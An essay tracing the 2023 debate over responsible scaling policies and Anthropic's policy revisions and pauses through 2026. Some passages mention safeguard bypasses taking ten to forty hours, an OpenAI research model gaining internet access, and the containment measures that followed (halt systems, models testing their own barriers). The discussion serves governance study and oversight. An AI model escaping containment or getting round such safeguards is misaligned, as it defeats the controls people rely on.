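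Campos mainly objected that RSPs did not specify how much risk is acceptable. A conventional risk assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of each danger and compares them with a limit set in advance. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP described ASL-3 models as "unlikely" to be able to survive on their own in the real world. Mowshowitz, who agreed with Campos on this, asked how unlikely. He wanted 99.9% confidence in each such judgement, or 99% at the very least. Without a number, two people could read the same test result and disagree about whether the company had kept its commitments.

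Campos also thought the assessments covered too few dangers. He objected to what he called the "White Knight Clause", in which a company justifies risky scaling by pointing to someone riskier, which every company can do. Mowshowitz thought a company might be right to scale unsafely in a bad enough emergency, but that it should have to break its policy openly to do so.

Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center and had helped to develop RSPs, gave an estimate that the policy lacked. He put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". He also called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary", and wanted outside audits of security and independent oversight of changes to the policy. His estimate partly answers Campos by showing that a supporter could quantify the risk. But it is far below the confidence Mowshowitz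 wanted, and it was his own judgement, not a limit that Anthropic had accepted.

### Christiano's and Karnofsky's defence

The two most prominent defenders of RSPs agreed with the critics on many points. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) said voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. He thought even very good RSPs would leave some risk, and that a lasting, global, enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce it further. But such a pause would be politically difficult and have serious downsides, so he did not want it to be the only option. He believed RSPs could deliver most of the benefit. He thought the current risk was low enough for companies to continue if they had a good plan for detecting and responding to any increase.

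Christiano expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had "significant reservations" if he had expected the reverse.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, published a post in late October. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now", he wrote. He was less sure about a partial pause, which might stop only the careful developers, or end at a bad moment and let everyone race ahead. He saw RSPs as a "robustly good compromise" between people with different views of the danger, but warned that governments might treat them as sufficient and do nothing more.

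Wasil welcomed this. He wrote that he would have been less critical of Anthropic and ARC Evals if they had been as "loud and clear" about the need for regulation. He still thought that a small improvement could do net harm by using up a brief period of political attention on something weak. The commenter "aysja" objected to the whole idea of compromise, arguing that nobody negotiates with a would-be murderer over how many limbs to give up. Another critic said that a compromise that had provoked this much opposition was hardly robust. Many of those who wanted a pause rejected what Karnofsky had hoped people with different views could accept.

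### The exchange between Hubinger and Habryka

Commenters on Karnofsky's post argued about Anthropic's own policy. Wasil had written that the policy did not say what would make Anthropic stop scaling, or under what conditions it would scale to ASL-4 and beyond.

Hubinger, who had avoided discussing Anthropic's RSP in the comments on his own essay, defended it at length here. He quoted the document with the important parts in bold, including the test for autonomous abilities, which had a pass mark of half the tasks. He wrote that this was "the basic substance of the RSP" and that he could not understand how anyone could read the policy and miss it. He said he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes".

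Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, sided with Wasil. He accepted that the policy contained real restrictions on deployment, but he thought most of the danger came from building the models. The policy required only that Anthropic put certain security measures in place before it continued scaling. Habryka did not count this as a condition for stopping, because Anthropic was confident that it could complete the measures and could do so whenever it liked, regardless of what its models could do. Anthropic had not yet supplied conditions for ASL-4 but had promised to do so.

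Hubinger was right that the document contained a test, a pass mark and an instruction to pause, and Habryka was right about what would follow from it. Suppose a model's test results trigger the ASL-3 requirements. If Anthropic finished its ASL-3 security a month earlier, training continues without a break, but if the security is six months late, training stops for six months. The length of the pause depends on how far behind the security work is, and a company that always finished that work on time would never pause.

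Another commenter accepted Habryka's prediction but saw nothing wrong with it, since RSPs are conditional pauses by design and a company that meets the standard early has no reason to stop. Christiano likewise valued the policy because it created urgency about security and made a pause more likely if security work fell behind. But a condition based on security didn't address the concern of people who wanted a pause because nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe. Only the ASL-4 rules, which Anthropic hadn't written, could make scaling depend on a scientific discovery.

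### What the slogan did

Much of this argument was about Hubinger's title. He explained that he meant the most effective way to pause that he knew of. One commenter objected that "done right" means something else, and Hubinger replied that he had no idea what else it could mean. The answer was that the most effective method available might still fail, whereas "done right" suggests that it works and that the alternatives are unacceptable. Someone asked why he had not used his plainer explanation as the title. David Krueger's main complaint was about capabilities evaluations, but he also strongly disagreed with the title, and Campos reversed its wording for his own.

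Another commenter suggested a ranking of three options. The best was a "hardcore" pause of perhaps 20 years, in which governments would halt the manufacture of advanced AI chips, then progress in algorithms, and then scaling. Good RSPs came second, and a single company pausing its own scaling came last. Hubinger could have agreed with most of this, since he had called a full stop unrealistic rather than undesirable, but his title didn't indicate that any option ranked above an RSP.

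Some critics also objected to the name "responsible scaling policy". In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue with Greenblatt, Habryka said that many of his concerns were about the term. He thought it implied that responsible scaling was possible and that developers should scale by default. Christiano conceded that it might not be the right name. Mowshowitz suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments", which would have suited Hubinger's argument better.

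Calling RSPs "pauses done right" also encouraged people to judge them as pauses, and Anthropic's was the only one they could judge. Even some critics praised it as a first attempt at a safety policy. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic "major kudos" and especially liked its promise to budget for a pause. As a pause, though, it looked like a set of promises still to be fulfilled. Scholl and aysja mocked this the following April Fools' Day in "OMMC Announces RIP", which is listed on LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* page. The spoof got 178 points, against 48 for Mowshowitz's review.

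### The Bletchley Park summit

While this went on in the forums, campaigners were trying to influence the summit. At its Bletchley protest, PauseAI (2023) acknowledged that AI companies were "locked in a race" and asked them to say publicly that they supported a pause in principle. This is close to what Wasil and Collman wanted from Anthropic, and a company could have done it while having an RSP. In October, Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI's American organisation, debated the YouTube educator Robert Miles on whether protest oversimplifies the issue too much to be worth doing.

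Control AI attacked RSPs by name. Its director, Andrea Miotti, also worked at Conjecture, Leahy's company. The group hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square and ran an online advertisement that used distorted colours to make Amodei look sinister. It also commissioned a YouGov poll. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a separate group with its own London billboards, reported that 60% of the British public supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

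In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, Control AI says that RSPs would let companies scale "without limits or guardrails". That was untrue of Anthropic's policy, which had limits, even if they were weak. The group takes credit for keeping scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué and says that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, refused to use the term when asked. This is the campaign's own account of its success, and the British government did use the idea elsewhere. Before the summit, it asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies under headings that included "responsible capability scaling".

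At the summit, Amodei gave critics part of what they had asked for by saying that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He hoped that governments would turn the best parts into testing regimes with proper oversight. The philosopher Toby Ord called this very helpful, because much of the criticism had assumed that companies were offering RSPs instead of regulation. Mowshowitz called the statement "a huge step in the right direction" and wished that Anthropic had put it in the policy itself. Like Christiano, he thought the value of RSPs would depend mostly on whether they made good regulation easier or harder to pass.

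## What became of Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. It loosened the commitment to pause in the early revisions and dropped it in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Nine months later it delayed training its next model anyway.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic added a clause under which it might lower its own requirements if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The clause was close to the escape clause that ARC Evals had suggested in 2023, and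 Anthropic had rejected the reasoning behind that suggestion in version 1.0. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the most notable changes in 2.0 but omits this one.

Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance. Staff now had to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using whatever tests they thought best. If a model reached the threshold for autonomous abilities, stricter safeguards no longer followed automatically. Anthropic would only test the model further and speed up its preparations. The original test of autonomous abilities, which Hubinger had cited in the policy's defence in 2023, was in force for thirteen months.

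At the same time, Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, but it thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated a model. Krueger had used chain-of-thought prompting as an example in his 2023 exchange with Hubinger.

In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level before building models that needed the current one. Under version 1.0, an unfinished definition of ASL-4 would have been enough to delay an ASL-3 model. Anthropic said that capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers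 of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

### ASL-3 without a pause

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month without stopping training, as Habryka had predicted in 2023. It activated them as a precaution because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people build biological weapons.

Karnofsky (2026) gives the fullest inside account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and he led the rewrite that became version 3.0. He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built better classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and many departments had to cooperate to keep them running.

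Habryka doubted that this would stop anyone determined, and estimated that someone could get past the safeguards on any model in about ten hours. Another commenter pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not then cover. A researcher involved in that test added that getting past the biological filters had later taken about 40 hours, and that the weakness was fixed once the team reported it.

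Karnofsky was less positive about security. Staff had disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even its own skilled engineers from stealing a model, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without its most ambitious measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic chose the lower standard in version 2.2. A commitment to pause until security is adequate is unlikely to lead to a pause if the company can also decide what counts as adequate.

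### What replaced the pause

In version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that once AI systems can automate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that not even a state-backed team could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

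Anthropic committed itself mainly to publishing two kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that found ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, it assesses the danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. Outside experts must review these reports only once Anthropic's models are "highly capable", though the company said it was already running trial reviews.

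In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In a third, it promises only to try to catch up.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clearly no competitor is close to one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
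| Competitors are careful | Every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

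The promises to delay do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, yet Anthropic cited this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

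The threshold is also high. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks set to accelerate further. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of it, they make a ninefold gain. Progress would have doubled in speed if they made two years' gain, 9 × 9 or 81-fold, in one year. Anthropic added in version 3.4 that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stayed level. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

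Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other situations. In April, Anthropic said in version 3.1 that it could, and in the current text it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. In version 3.2, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, but the Trust still has no veto over changes to the policy.

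### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic said that three problems together had made the old policy unworkable.

One problem was that Anthropic's models had come close to some thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still unclear, and such studies take so long that better models are available by the time they finish. Tests of whether a model could do AI research were becoming ambiguous too. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the relevant threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had done so, and that its assessments were more subjective than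 it would like.

Politics was another factor. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly and US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Finally, a company acting alone might not be able to meet the requirements for more advanced models. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that was easy to comply with, but said this would have defeated the purpose.

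These difficulties are real, and critics had raised two of them in advance. A commenter in the 2023 debate had argued that nobody could write a clear criterion for "too dangerous". Habryka says he repeatedly told people that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them, and that staff dismissed this. A policy also doesn't have to let a developer continue when the risk is unclear. Under the rule Aguirre and Collman wanted, a developer that could not tell whether its model was dangerous would have had to stop.

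Karnofsky said the old commitment had come close to taking effect. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way for Anthropic to have the required security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either alone, because he expected a unilateral pause to make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its competitors, though he thought one might be right in some future circumstances.

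He also thought the commitment was damaging the tests. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these lines, its policy would require it to slow down or stop, which would seriously harm the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgements. This is a serious problem for any conditional pause in which the developer judges its own test results, because a stricter penalty makes it more tempting to find that the model has not crossed the line. Hubinger had suggested an external auditor, which could reduce the problem, but Anthropic removed the penalty instead.

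### The dispute over a broken promise

Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of RSPs in 2023. He wrote that the goals were to get companies to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for how easily people had come to think it was binding itself to pause. He said he would have proposed something far less ambitious if he had known that people would treat later changes as dishonourable.

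His account of what he intended may well be accurate, but he did not work at Anthropic when it wrote version 1.0, and the company's own description was much firmer. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the first version as a commitment to pause if those safeguards weren't ready.

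Habryka called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he should hold the company to the thresholds. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whom he had found consistent. He quoted Hubinger's 2023 defence of the policy as an example of what he had heard from others.

Hubinger replied that the quotation didn't support the charge. He said that in 2023 he had been answering someone who claimed the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He maintained that it did, and that whether Anthropic might later change the policy was a different question. He added that people should now "downweight the theory of change of RSPs", meaning put less faith in his account of how RSPs would make AI safer. That account had always depended on governments turning RSPs into regulation,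 which he now considered extremely unlikely. In his view, version 3.0 relied on transparency instead.

Habryka was not satisfied, and compared Anthropic to a website that tells a worried user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. He thought a pause had always depended mainly on whether Anthropic's leaders considered it a good idea, since they could change the rules if they didn't.

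Hubinger's reading of his own words is defensible. But in 2023 Wasil and Habryka were trying to find out what Anthropic would do, and the text Hubinger quoted to them turned out to be a poor guide.

Habryka concluded that "if-then commitments are dead" and that safety advocates should campaign directly for rules that slow development now. Another commenter conceded that Habryka's view of RSPs had aged better than their own. Karnofsky drew a different lesson. He had seen almost no political support for slowing AI immediately, and he thought the past three years were even stronger evidence against campaigning for a pause now than against RSPs.

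### Regulation and the later steps of Hubinger's plan

Doubts about the second step of Hubinger's plan, in which governments make RSPs mandatory, were already growing in early 2025. The review of *RSPs are pauses done right* that disputed calling voluntary RSPs "pauses done right" also found the plan less promising than in 2023. The reviewer saw no likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt a reasonable RSP before very advanced AI arrived, and pointed out that even Anthropic had not yet written its ASL-4 requirements. Even if companies adopted good policies, the reviewer doubted that the United States would enforce them. The EU's AI Act came closest, but the reviewer thought the EU had too little leverage over technology companies for the Act to last. The reviewer still thought purely voluntary RSPs could be useful if a company was open about when it would go ahead without adequate safety.

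Governments have since adopted part of the idea. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Codes of Practice under the EU's AI Act have started to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. It credits RSPs and similar policies with helping to shape these rules, and GovAI agrees. Hubinger's prediction that voluntary commitments would lead to regulation was therefore partly right. But these rules mainly require developers to have a policy and publish it. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he didn't think regulation had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause in particular circumstances.

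Later that year, after Hubinger had made his "extremely unlikely" assessment, the US federal government became more active, though not in the way he had described. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in the law and national security publication Lawfare called the government's new arrangements a licensing system in practice, even though the official framework is voluntary. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about that framework, so outsiders could not tell what a developer had to show. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, which the news site Transformer judged made strong AI legislation much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

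*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that such a law include mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI systems, and measures to control the overall pace of development. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, for the speed limit, Amodei suggested developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. A fixed wait doesn't require a test of whether the model is dangerous, so it avoids the ambiguity that undid Anthropic's thresholds, but it doesn't ensure that the model is safe when the wait ends.

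The last steps of Hubinger's plan depended on understanding-based evaluations, but Anthropic does not make further scaling depend on any such evaluation. In version 3.4 of its policy, the company plans to use interpretability, the study of how models work internally, when it assesses their behaviour. It also recommends that developers across the industry provide evidence that their models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage, but lets them decide how to show it.

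### The pauses of 2026

Two leading companies halted some of their work in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning (training by rewards). On 20 September it stopped a longer list of activities after one of its research models gained limited internet access. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI then paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains them with no live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

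The September pause resembled the kind Hubinger had in mind, since the company found a danger, stopped, and resumed work with stronger protections. But an incident, rather than a capabilities evaluation, triggered it, and it lasted eleven days. It shows that a leading developer can stop its most important work at short notice, but Collman had asked companies to prepare for pauses lasting years.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, gives the new start date as January instead of November. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to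 improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows people's intentions and values. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It would also try a 14-day version of the waiting period he wanted for the industry.

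This was a unilateral pause, the kind Anthropic had stopped promising in February. Amodei did not tie it to any published threshold, and the company can resume once it is satisfied. He still called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The delay weakens Karnofsky's argument that a company pausing alone would look foolish and help its competitors, at least for a pause this short. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose about 7% when the market opened. The delay does not refute Karnofsky's doubt about policies like the old RSP, which was only that they would cause a company to slow down significantly.
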